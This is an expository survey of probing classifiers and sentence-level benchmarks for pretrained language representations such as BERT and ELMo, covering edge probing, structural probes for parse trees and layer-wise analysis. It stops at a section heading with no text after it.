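# Probing classifiers and sentence-level benchmarks as tests of what pretrained language representations encode

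## Pretrained representations and two ways of testing them

A pretrained language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict words. As it predicts, it turns each word into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Other programs can use those vectors to tag parts of speech, find names or judge whether a film review is favourable. A model's representation of a word, a span of words or a sentence is the vector, or set of vectors, it computes for that text.

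The individual numbers in a pretrained representation are learned, not chosen by hand, and people can't interpret them by looking at them. To find out what linguistic knowledge they encode, researchers mostly use one of two methods. In probing, they train a small classifier to predict some property of the text, such as the tense of its main verb, from the vectors alone. In benchmarking, they train and score the model on a public task with a fixed test set. Both methods produce a score, and most of the debate is about how to interpret it.

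### From a sentence to vectors

The smallest unit a model handles is the token, which is a word or a piece of one. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a Google model of the same name that became a popular subject for this kind of testing. BERT has a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, so it keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces. It looks up each token's vector in a table, adds information about the token's position, and passes the results through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in the vectors of all the tokens and produces a new vector for each token that includes information from the others. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the larger has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. For a ten-token sentence, the smaller model therefore produces thirteen vectors per token, counting the input, or just under 100,000 numbers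 in all.

The vector in the table is context-free, meaning that it is the same wherever the token appears. Older collections of word vectors, such as word2vec and GloVe, contain only context-free vectors, and *Contextual Word Representations* (2019) likens them to lookup tables. These vectors handle ambiguous words poorly. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt gives the example of a sentence that uses "record" once as a noun and once as a verb. A classifier that sees only the table's vector has to give both the same tag, so it gets one wrong.

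The vectors from the later layers are contextual, meaning that they depend on the rest of the sentence. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, illustrated this with the word "play". Its nearest neighbours among the GloVe vectors were words like "game", "players" and "football", none of them specific to the theatre. Their model, ELMo, gave "play" a different vector in each sentence. Its vector in a sentence about a baseball fielder was closest to its vector in a sentence about another ballplayer, and its vector in a sentence about Broadway was closest to its vector in a sentence about actors and their roles.

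A contextual vector also encodes much about the other words in its sentence. *Spying on your neighbors* (2020) reports that classifiers could often identify a sentence's subject noun from the vectors of the other words. In BERT, vectors throughout the sentence carried information about the subject, while in ELMo this information dropped off sharply.

A recent experiment with brain recordings suggests how much of a vector can be context. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) describes an attempt to identify which of 50 words a person was reading by predicting the word's language-model vector from electrical activity at the scalp. The method picked the right word 4.8% of the time when it predicted the context-free vectors of layer 0, compared with 2% by chance, and 33.0% of the time when it predicted the vectors of layer 8. But replacing the layer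 8 prediction with the one made for an earlier word in the same passage still gave 27.9%, so most of the improvement came from the passage rather than the word.

Pretraining gives the vectors their content. ELMo consists of two networks. One reads from left to right and learns to predict each token $t_k$ from those before it, so that training raises the probability it assigns to a whole text of $N$ tokens:

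$$p(t_1,\dots,t_N)=\prod_{k=1}^{N}p(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

ELMo joins the vectors of two networks, one trained to predict each word from the words before it and the other from the words after it. BERT uses a single network. Its training procedure selects 15% of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with a blank symbol, and trains the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. BERT also learns to tell whether one stretch of text followed another in the source.

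Neither model is given a grammar, but a network that has to fill the gap in "the ___ is closing soon" will do better if its vector for the gap encodes that a noun belongs there. For the same reason, words that can replace one another, such as "gin" and "vodka" in *Contextual Word Representations*, may well end up with similar vectors. So it is plausible that grammatical information appears as a by-product of prediction. The tests have to establish whether it does, and how much.

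ELMo and BERT were designed to supply representations for other tasks. The generative models behind today's chatbots and agents mostly follow the design of GPT, in which each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones to its left. This restriction lets a model write text one token at a time. Devlin and colleagues note that people often call BERT's two-sided design an "encoder" and the left-to-right design a "decoder", but probing work commonly uses "encoder" for any pretrained network whose representations are being tested. Generative models also compute a vector for each token at each layer, so researchers can probe them in the same way, but these vectors can't contain information from later tokens. In "the Met is closing soon", a left-to-right model computes its vector for "Met" from "the Met" only, whereas BERT's vector also draws on "is closing soon".

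### What a probe is

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) defines the method formally. A model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$, computing a representation $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$. A probe $g$ is a separate classifier that maps $f_l(x)$ to $\hat{z}$, a prediction of some linguistic property $z$. The researcher keeps $f$ fixed, trains $g$ on sentences labeled with $z$, and tests it on held-out sentences.

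Take the sentence about the Met again, in lower case so that the capital letter gives nothing away. "Met" is usually the past tense of "meet", but here it is a noun, the name of a museum or an opera house. The input $x$ is the sentence and the property $z$ is the part of speech of its second word. A simple probe computes

$$\hat{z}=\operatorname{softmax}(W h+b)$$

where $h$ is the vector for "met" at the chosen layer, $W$ is a table of weights with one row per part of speech, $b$ is a list of constants, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The probe never sees the spelling of the word or its neighbours. All it has is the 768 numbers in $h$. If $h$ comes from the context-free table, the probe will most likely answer "verb", since that is right for nearly every other "met" it has seen. If it answers "noun" from a contextual vector, the information must have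 reached $h$ from the surrounding words.

One sentence is too little evidence, so real experiments average over thousands. Peters and colleagues trained a linear classifier of this kind on ELMo's vectors for newspaper text. It tagged 97.3% of words correctly from the first contextual layer, while the best purpose-built tagger in their comparison reached 97.8%. The probe's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because most words nearly always have the same part of speech and a context-free vector is enough to tag them. Researchers therefore often train the same probe on context-free vectors as a lexical baseline and measure the difference in accuracy. Edge probing, a later and influential design, applies the same idea to one or two marked spans of a sentence.

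An encoder is frozen if its weights stay fixed while a classifier trains on top of it, and fine-tuned if its weights train too. Probing requires a frozen encoder because fine-tuning could put the property being tested into the vectors, and the probe could then detect something that pretraining had not encoded.

The choice between fine-tuning a model and freezing it can make little practical difference. Devlin and colleagues tried both on finding names in news text. Fine-tuning the smaller BERT gave a score of 96.4, and using vectors from the top four layers of the frozen model gave 96.1. However, they fed the frozen vectors into a two-layer recurrent network, which itself combines information from across the sentence. That network scored 91.0 even with BERT's context-free vectors, which shows how much a strong classifier can contribute.

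### Benchmarks, accuracy and F1

Three benchmarks recur in this literature. In SST-2, the model has to classify a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. MNLI tests natural language inference, in which the model has to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. SQuAD provides a question and a Wikipedia passage, and the model has to mark the words in the passage that answer the question.

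To test BERT this way, researchers add a small output layer and fine-tune all the parameters. For SST-2 and MNLI, the new layer uses only the vector of a special token at the start of the input. For SQuAD, it scores every token as a possible start or end of the answer.

Accuracy, the measure for SST-2 and MNLI, is the share of cases in which the prediction matches the correct label. It means little without knowing what guessing would achieve, which is about 50% when two labels are equally common and much more when one label dominates. Most words in a newspaper are not names, for instance, so a program that never marks a name would score a high accuracy at finding them. F1 guards against this. It combines precision $P$, the share of the program's answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of the right answers that it finds:

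$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The program that marks no names has a recall of zero, so its F1 is also zero. On SQuAD, the same formula measures the word overlap between the predicted and reference answers. If the reference is "north gate" and the model marks only "gate", precision is 1, recall is one half, and F1 is about 0.67.

The larger BERT scored 94.9% on SST-2 and 86.7% on MNLI. On the first version of SQuAD, an ensemble of BERT models with extra training data reached an F1 of 93.2, above the human score of 91.2. However, the three tasks depend on the representations in different ways. When Devlin and colleagues pretrained a version of the smaller BERT to read only from left to right, its F1 on SQuAD fell from 87.9 to 77.8, while its accuracy on SST-2 fell only from 92.6% to 92.1%.

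### The first probes

Researchers began probing sentence vectors partly because they were dissatisfied with benchmarks. In *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) noted that spotting a negation was enough to identify 86.4% of the contradictory pairs in SICK, an inference benchmark, so a good score did not show that a model had combined the meanings of the words. They proposed testing the vectors for more specific information, much as neuroscientists decode what a person is reading from brain activity.

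In their trial, every sentence contained the word "school", and a classifier had to tell whether the school was doing something or having something done to it. Averages of context-free word vectors scored 48%, no better than chance, while Skip-Thought, a network that reads words in order, scored 91%. When the classifier only had to tell whether "school" was in a sentence, all the methods scored 100%. The researchers cautioned that simple word-order rules could correctly classify sentences as plain as theirs.

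Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested whether sentence vectors encode length, word content and word order. Averaging word vectors discards their order, yet a classifier given the average and the vectors of two words in the sentence could tell which word came first 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This is probably because some words tend to precede others in English. With sentence vectors from a recurrent network, accuracy reached 91%, and the gap between the two scores is more informative than the 91% alone.

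Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) applied the method on a larger scale in *What you can cram into a single vector*, using ten tasks with 100,000 training sentences each. For the tense task, they made sure that no verb in the test set had been a target in training. Averaged word vectors still scored 89.1% on the tense of the main verb, largely because the other verbs in a sentence usually share its tense. More awkwardly, one network with random weights, which had learned nothing beyond its input word vectors, did about as well as trained versions at detecting whether a word in the sentence had been swapped.

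They also compared probing results with benchmark results across more than 40 kinds of sentence vector. Vectors from which a probe could recover the words in a sentence tended to score higher on every benchmark in the comparison. This is some evidence that scores on those benchmarks depended more on information about vocabulary than about structure.

ELMo and BERT appeared the same year, and researchers shifted their attention from single sentence vectors to the vectors of individual tokens at each layer. Probing has remained in use as newer models have replaced these two. *Holmes*, by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, is a benchmark of linguistic competence built from classifier probes. The *NN&LING Structural Probe Lecture* (2026), from a university course, takes it as known that probes can decode part of speech and grammatical number from a language model's vectors.

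### Present, extractable, used

A good score can support at least three different claims, and papers do not always make clear which one is meant. The weakest is that the property is present in the representation. *Information theoretic probing for linguistic structure* takes this view and treats probing as a way to estimate mutual information. This is the amount by which the representation reduces uncertainty about the property, however much computation is needed to extract the information. On this view, one should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex.

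But a representation can very easily contain information about a sentence without reflecting any knowledge of grammar. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, observe that an encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the original does, and that giving every sentence its own serial number preserves everything about the sentence in the same sense.

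In practice, probing measures whether a property is extractable, meaning that a classifier of a stated kind can learn to recover it. The result depends on the classifier. A linear probe may fail where a larger network succeeds, so a failure does not show that the property is absent. Hewitt treats any successful extraction as a lower bound on what a network encodes, and argues for crediting the network with whatever is easier to predict from its representations than from its input. This argument justifies the lexical baseline, which measures how easy the property is to predict before the network's layers process the input.

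The strongest claim is that the model uses the property, meaning that its output depends on it. Showing that a probe can extract the property does not establish this. Adi and colleagues found that a probe can predict sentence length from averaged word vectors well above chance. They traced this to the averaging itself, since the random components of the vectors cancel as more are averaged, which makes the resulting vector smaller. The average therefore contains information about length, but nothing in the averaging depends on that information. A trained network could likewise carry grammatical information that its output does not depend on.

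Hewitt accepts the point but says it doesn't matter much for his purposes. He argues that people adapt a pretrained network to many tasks, often without ever looking at its original predictions, so it is worth knowing what they could extract from the network. That is a fair defence for someone choosing a network to build on, but it does not help someone who wants to know why BERT filled a particular gap with a particular word.

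Benchmark scores have a different weakness. A fine-tuned model's answer on MNLI depends on something in its input, but the score does not show whether that is the logical relation between the two sentences or only a cue such as the word "not".

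## How edge probing works and what it found

A probe on a single sentence vector can show that the tense of the main verb is extractable, but not where in the sentence that information comes from. The vector combines all the words, so a clue at one end of the sentence may help the probe answer a question about the other end. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What Do You Learn from Context?*, designed edge probing to avoid this problem. Their classifier receives only the vectors of one or two marked spans and must predict something that usually depends on the whole sentence, such as who is doing what to whom.

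### From a marked span to a score

The "edge" in the name is a link in a graph. Tenney and colleagues treat an annotated sentence as a graph whose edges carry labels, and they test each edge separately. For a sentence with tokens $t_0, t_1, \dots, t_n$, a labelled edge is

$$\{s^{(1)}, s^{(2)}, L\}$$

where $s^{(1)}$ and $s^{(2)}$ are spans of neighbouring tokens and $L$ is the set of labels that apply. Tasks about a single word or phrase leave out the second span. The notation $[i,j)$ means that a span starts at token $i$ and stops just before token $j$.

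Semantic role labelling identifies the part that each participant plays in an event. In "I eat strawberry ice cream", with words counted from zero, the verb "eat" is the span $[1,2)$ and "strawberry ice cream" is the span $[2,5)$. The correct label for this pair of spans is A1, the usual role of the thing acted on. "I", the eater, would have the label A0.

The frozen encoder first turns each token in the sentence into a vector, which has 1,024 numbers for the larger BERT. If the encoder splits a word into pieces, an alignment program extends the span to cover them all. In the best-scoring set-up, the probe uses a weighted sum of each token's vectors from every layer, including the context-free one, and learns the weights as it trains.

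The probe then shrinks each vector $e_i$ to 256 numbers:

$$e_i^{(k)} = A^{(k)} e_i + b^{(k)}$$

Here $k$ is 1 for the first span and 2 for the second. Each span has its own table of weights $A^{(k)}$, so the probe can extract one kind of information from the verb and another from its argument.

Spans differ in length, but the classifier needs an input of fixed size. The probe therefore merges the vectors in each span by attention pooling. It learns to compute a relevance score $z_i^{(k)}$ for each token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum:

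$$r^{(k)} = \sum_{i \in s^{(k)}} a_i^{(k)} e_i^{(k)}, \qquad a^{(k)} = \operatorname{softmax}(z^{(k)})$$

"Eat" is alone in its span, so its weight is 1. The weights for "strawberry", "ice" and "cream" might be 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Each sum covers only the tokens inside its span, so neither includes the vector for "I". If the probe benefits from the fact that "eat" already has a subject, the vectors for the other four words must encode it.

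Finally, the probe joins the two span vectors into one of 512 numbers and passes it through a two-layer network to get a vector $h$. An output layer computes a separate probability for each label $\ell$:

$$P(\text{label}_\ell = 1) = \sigma(Wh+b)_\ell$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. There are 66 role labels, so the output for our example is 66 probabilities, and training raises the one for A1 and lowers the other 65. Unlike softmax outputs, these probabilities don't have to add up to one, so the same design can handle tasks where several labels apply at once.

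The score is a binary F1, which counts every label on every edge as a separate yes-or-no decision. A probe that marks "strawberry ice cream" as both A1 and A0 gets one true positive and one false positive. The counts cover the whole test set, so common labels affect the score far more than rare ones.

The probe is given gold spans, which are spans marked by human annotators, so its task is much easier than parsing. A full semantic role labeller would have to find that "strawberry ice cream" is an argument of "eat" before labelling it, whereas the probe is given the argument and only has to label it. Tenney and colleagues chose the easier task to isolate particular phenomena, and they warn that their scores are not comparable with those of systems that also have to find the spans.

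### The eight tasks

The suite takes eight standard annotation tasks and recasts each as edge labelling. Two of the tasks use two datasets each.

| Task | Example of a labelled edge | Data | Training targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand": noun | OntoNotes | 2.1 million |
| Constituents | "is a global brand": verb phrase | OntoNotes | 1.9 million |
| Dependencies | "Atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun": subject | English Web Treebank | 204,000 |
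| Named entities | "Disney": organisation | OntoNotes | 128,000 |
| Semantic roles | "eat" and "strawberry ice cream": A1 | OntoNotes | 599,000 |
| Coreference | "Disney" and a later "it": same thing | OntoNotes | 248,000 |
| Coreference, Winograd type | "Characters" and "they": same thing | Definite Pronoun Resolution | 1,800 |
| Proto-roles | "It" and "endorsed": aware, existed afterwards | SPR1 and SPR2 | 7,600 and 4,900 |
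| Relations | "burst" and "pressure": cause and effect | SemEval 2010 | 6,900 |

Constituents are the phrases that make up a sentence, and dependencies are the grammatical links between single words. Coreference is the relation between two mentions of the same thing. OntoNotes, a large corpus with several layers of annotation, marks only the pairs that corefer, so Tenney and colleagues used all other pairs of mentions as negative examples.

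Winograd-type sentences are a harder test of coreference, because grammar alone doesn't determine what the pronoun refers to. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", "they" could refer to either group, and a reader has to work out who would want that. The dataset has equal numbers of true and false pairs, so guessing scores about 50.

Proto-roles replace a single role label, such as A1, with a list of properties that the label leaves out. Rudinger, Teichert and colleagues illustrate them with "The cat ate the rat" in *Neural-Davidsonian Semantic Proto-role Labeling* (2018). Both animals were aware of the event and changed state, but only the cat chose to take part and existed afterwards.

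### The scores

Tenney and colleagues tested ELMo, GPT, both sizes of BERT, and CoVe, an encoder trained to translate English into German. Each model had its own lexical baseline. The table gives the results for ELMo and the larger BERT. The last column is BERT's gain over its baseline divided by the distance from that baseline to a perfect score of 100.

| Task | ELMo baseline | ELMo | BERT-large baseline | BERT-large | Share of baseline error removed by BERT-large |
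|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 | 74% |
| Constituents | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 | 58% |
| Dependencies | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 | 77% |
| Named entities | 92.0 | 95.6 | 91.8 | 96.5 | 57% |
| Semantic roles | 74.1 | 90.1 | 76.5 | 92.3 | 67% |
| Coreference (OntoNotes) | 75.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 | 65% |
| Coreference (Winograd) | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 61.4 | 18% |
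| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 80.1 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 30% |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.6 | 84.1 | 14% |
| Relations | 55.7 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 82.4 | 60% |
| Average | 75.4 | 84.4 | 75.2 | 87.3 | |

The larger BERT averages 87.3, about 12 points above its lexical baseline. GPT and ELMo both average 84.4, and CoVe averages 78.1. But a lexical baseline, which uses only word identity, already averages 75 and scores about 90 on parts of speech and named entities. ELMo's gain over its lexical baseline is 15.4 points on constituents and 1.0 on SPR2.

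On the Winograd data, every encoder scored between 53 and 55 except the larger BERT, which scored 61.4. That score is an average over five runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 points either way. Some runs scored in the mid-50s and others in the high 60s. With only 379 test examples, the result is weak evidence that the larger BERT encodes something the smaller one doesn't.

A gain over the lexical baseline could have several sources, so Tenney and colleagues added three more baselines for ELMo to separate them. The first tests the architecture by keeping ELMo's context-free layer but replacing all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices, which mix the word vectors without any knowledge from pretraining. This network still clearly beat the lexical baseline, because even random mixing carries some information from one word to the next. But ELMo's learned weights accounted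 for over 70% of the total improvement.

The other two baselines test how much of the gain can be achieved with only the nearest words. The researchers replaced the probe's projection with a convolution, a layer that computes each token's vector from the context-free vectors of the token and its neighbours. The convolution closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and ELMo with one neighbour on each side, and 79% with two. On constituents, the wider convolution matched ELMo.

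So most of these scores don't require information from far away in the sentence. That doesn't mean ELMo's vectors encode little beyond neighbouring words, because the convolution learned from the labelled examples which neighbours matter, while ELMo's layers stayed frozen. The averages also hide a difference on distant words. When the researchers sorted the dependency results by distance, ELMo's F1 was only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words, while the scores of the convolutions and the random network fell rapidly with distance.

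### Does the evidence favour syntax over semantics?

Tenney and colleagues concluded that contextual vectors encode syntax more than higher-level semantics, because the gains over the lexical baselines were largest on syntactic tasks. This became one of the best-known findings about these models, but the results support it less firmly than they appear to.

Whether ELMo's gains are mainly syntactic or semantic depends first on how the tasks are sorted. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025), which uses the same suite, counts parts of speech, constituents and dependencies as syntactic and the rest as semantic. Under that division, ELMo's two largest gains, on relations and semantic roles, are both semantic. Tenney and colleagues found that core roles, such as A0 and A1, account for most of the gain on semantic roles, and a sentence's grammar largely determines those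 roles. They explain the gain on relations by noting that a word like "caused" is often enough to identify the relation. Giving the lexical baseline an unordered list of the words in the sentence closed more than 70% of its gap with ELMo. The gain on relations is therefore poor evidence that ELMo encodes semantics, even though the task is classed as semantic.

The size of a gain also depends on the baseline score. CoVe gains 25.4 points on constituents and ELMo gains 15.4, yet ELMo has the higher final score. CoVe's baseline uses GloVe vectors and scores 56.1, while ELMo's baseline is its context-free layer, which builds vectors from a word's letters and so has access to endings like "-ing". A task with a baseline of 92 can gain at most 8 points. Measuring the share of the baseline's error that a model removes corrects for this, and on that measure the larger BERT does slightly better on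 OntoNotes coreference than on constituents.

This leaves the proto-roles and the Winograd sentences as the main evidence that the representations are weak on semantics. But a perfect score may not be possible on the proto-role data. A single crowd worker labelled SPR1. For SPR2, researchers averaged two workers' ratings. Opitz and Frank (2019), in *An Argument-Marker Model for Syntax-Agnostic Proto-Role Labeling*, suspect that this is a poor way to produce a yes-or-no label. They also found that always giving the most common answer scores 65.0 on SPR2 overall, and 98.0 on whether a participant existed during the event.

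Systems built specially for the task do hardly better than the probes. The best in Opitz and Frank's comparison, a vote among 50 networks that used BERT's vectors, scored 84.9 on SPR2 and 86.8 on SPR1. A version with GloVe vectors scored 84.0 on SPR2. If about 85 is the practical limit, the probe gained 2.5 of the roughly three points available above the larger BERT's lexical baseline of 81.6. The best score so far is not a true ceiling, though, and such a small training set may limit every system's score. Rarer properties also remain hard, and the same 50-network vote scored only 38.0 on whether a participant changed location.

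The choice of labels also affects probing results, as Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) found in *A Matter of Framing* when they probed a multilingual BERT with three role inventories for the same sentences. Two of these were PropBank, which has 5 role labels in their English data and stays close to syntax, and FrameNet, which has 189 and defines roles by meaning. They also reported that a simpler probe could extract proto-role properties from BERT, contrary to earlier reports.

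The comparison within semantic roles is more convincing than any comparison between tasks. Core roles and non-core roles, such as purpose and cause, come from the same corpus, and ELMo's lexical baseline scores about the same on both, 73.6 and 75.4. Context adds 19.0 points for core roles and 8.8 for the others. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because core roles have more than twice as many training examples and fewer labels to choose from. Still, it supports the narrower claim that the encoders make roles that follow from grammatical position easier to extract than roles that depend more on meaning.

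### Recovering a whole parse tree

Edge probing gives the classifier the correct structure, as marked by annotators, and tests whether it can predict the labels from the vectors. It therefore can't show whether the vectors encode the structure itself. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) describes a test for the unlabeled structure.

The structure is a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (Hewitt, 2019) gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" comes right before "was", but the subject of "was" is "chef". In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, through "to", "ran" and "chef".

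The distances between all pairs of words are enough to reconstruct the tree, since words at distance 1 are linked and all others are not. Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for a way to read these distances off the vectors. They didn't expect the whole vector to encode syntax, because it has much else to encode. So their probe learns a matrix $B$ that maps each vector into a new space, where it measures the squared distance:

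$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

Training adjusts $B$ to make these squared distances as close as possible to the distances $d_T$ in trees that follow human annotation:

$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_{T_\ell}(w_i,w_j) - d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 \right|$$

The outer sum runs over the training sentences $s_\ell$. A sentence of $n$ words has $n^2$ pairs, so dividing by $n^2$ keeps long sentences from dominating the sum. The entire probe is the matrix $B$, which is the same for every sentence.

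To parse a new sentence, the probe computes the distance between every pair of words and builds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words at the smallest total distance. Its score, the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), is the percentage of correct links that appear in the predicted tree. The chef sentence has eleven words and ten links, so a tree with eight correct links would score 80. UUAS does not count the direction of links, but a second probe estimates each word's depth in the tree from the length of its transformed vector, and the deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

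On newspaper text, the best layer of the larger BERT scored 82.5 and the best layer of ELMo 77.0. Linking every word to the next one scored 48.9. ELMo's context-free vectors scored 26.8, which shows that the probe can't learn to parse from word identity alone. Adding a random recurrent layer on top of those vectors raised the score to 59.8, mostly with trees that differed only slightly from the word-by-word chain. For the larger BERT, the second probe identified the root of the tree, the word that depends on no other, in about 90% of sentences. Allowing $B$ more than 64 or 128 output dimensions brought no further improvement, so the syntactic information is compact.

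These results support a stronger claim than edge probing can. One linear map turns the vectors of any sentence into something close to its parse tree, though pretraining included no parse trees. The attachment score is harder to interpret. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the same matrix $B$ but trained it as a parser, so that only the links between words mattered, not the distances between all pairs. On a multilingual BERT, their version had a higher attachment score in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe's distances correlated better with the true ones in all nine. A UUAS of 82.5 therefore doesn't measure how much syntax BERT encodes, since an equally simple probe with a different training objective can extract more. Hewitt and Manning had expected more powerful probes to parse better, and described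 theirs as a test of one strict hypothesis about distances.

Later work has applied the method to larger models and examined where it fails. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on BERT and two models with 7 billion parameters, and found that the probes tend to link words that are close together. They tested this with sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where adverbs separate the subject from its verb. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. The probes also did worse on deeply nested structures, while the predictability of the words made little difference.

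Probe scores also vary widely between grammatical relations, which the average doesn't show. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each relation separately in five models. The probes did best on relations with a small, fixed set of words, such as passive auxiliaries, and worst on links between clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". The distance between the two words and the variety of words that could head the relation explained most of the variation. How common the relation was didn't explain it. This limits how abstract the encoded syntax is, since a subject has the same grammatical role however far it is from the verb.

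There is also evidence that the vectors encode distinctions missing from the trees used to train the probe. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, compared questions like "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In the trees for all three, the person eating is one link from the verb. In all 13 models, the probe's distance between the two was longer in the "expect" question than in the "see" question, and shorter in the "think" question. The differences were modest, roughly 5 to 20% of the distance, but the probe can't have learned them from trees that treat the three cases alike. Chen and Chin attribute them to a kind of clause boundary proposed in generative grammar, which fits the pattern, though other descriptions are possible.

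A higher attachment score does not establish that a model has a better command of grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models and found that the score did not predict how often a model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair than to the ungrammatical one.

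## Which layers carry which linguistic information

The probes in the edge probing experiments used all of an encoder's layers at once, so their scores show that BERT's vectors encode semantic roles, for example, but not at what depth. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tried to measure the depth in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. In a classical pipeline, one program tags parts of speech, the next uses the tags to parse the sentence, and later ones use the parse to label semantic roles and resolve coreference. Tenney and colleagues reported that the same steps appear in the same order in BERT's layers, although nobody built them in, and this became a widely accepted account of the model.

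### Two measures of depth

Their first tool was already part of the probe: the weighted sum that combines a token's vectors from all the layers. For a task $\tau$, the sum is

$$h_{i,\tau}=\gamma_\tau\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}s_\tau^{(\ell)}h_i^{(\ell)},\qquad s_\tau=\operatorname{softmax}(a_\tau)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, and layer 0 is the context-free table. The probe learns one number $a_\tau^{(\ell)}$ per layer, and the softmax turns these numbers into the scalar mixing weights $s_\tau^{(\ell)}$. The factor $\gamma_\tau$ only rescales the result. A large weight suggests that the layer is useful for the task, and the centre of gravity gives the average layer that the probe draws on:

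$$\bar{E}_s[\ell]=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\ell\cdot s_\tau^{(\ell)}$$

The weights don't show how many layers a correct answer requires. Probing each layer separately wouldn't show it either, because the information about a span may be spread over several layers, and higher layers can lose what lower ones encoded. For cumulative scoring, Tenney and colleagues therefore trained a series of probes. The first had only layer 0, the next had layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full model. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the improvement that comes with adding it:

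$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}=\operatorname{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell)})-\operatorname{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)})$$

The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

$$\text{expected layer}=\frac{1\,\Delta_\tau^{(1)}+2\,\Delta_\tau^{(2)}+\dots+L\,\Delta_\tau^{(L)}}{\Delta_\tau^{(1)}+\Delta_\tau^{(2)}+\dots+\Delta_\tau^{(L)}}$$

An invented model with three contextual layers shows how the two measures work:

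| Layer | Mixing weight | Cumulative score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.70 | |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The centre of gravity is 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.0. The expected layer is (1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.06 + 3 × 0.02) / 0.18, or 1.56. Its sums start at layer 1, so they exclude both the 0.70 scored from word identity and the 0.12 not gained at any layer. The expected layer is roughly the layer at which the probe first gets an example right, counting only examples that need context and that the probe gets right at some layer.

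### The order in BERT

In the larger, 24-layer BERT, parts of speech came earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer version showed the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth. Named entities fit this order less clearly. One contextual layer was enough to label many of them, but the score kept improving slowly up to the high layers, perhaps because telling an organisation from a country or city takes more context.

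The syntactic tasks also depended on fewer layers. But for relations and proto-roles, the mixing weights were close to uniform and performance improved gradually across nearly the whole network. Tenney and colleagues left open whether BERT represents these properties poorly or whether semantic information is inherently harder to localise.

The two measures put the same task at very different depths. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow heuristics, which let a probe guess many examples from simple statistics long before the hard ones become solvable. In the text they used to trace individual sentences, 89% of part-of-speech tags were correct at layer 0. The expected layer thus mostly reflects the easier examples. The mixing weights must also work for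 the hard examples, and the largest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layer that still improved the score. In the toy case, layer 1 brings the biggest gain, but drawing on it helps a probe little if layer 3 keeps the same information and adds to it.

The order is an average, and individual sentences can depart from it. One example in the paper begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". At the lower layers of the smaller BERT, the entity probe labels "toronto" as a place. Further up, the role probe identifies "toronto" as the thing being smoked, and the entity label then changes to organisation, which is correct because the sentence is about a baseball team. Tenney and colleagues interpret this as a higher-level decision correcting a lower-level one. But they observed only that two separately trained probes changed their outputs one after the other, which doesn't show that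 the role information caused the new entity label. They also chose ambiguous sentences on purpose, so the examples don't show how common such revisions are.

### Does the order hold up?

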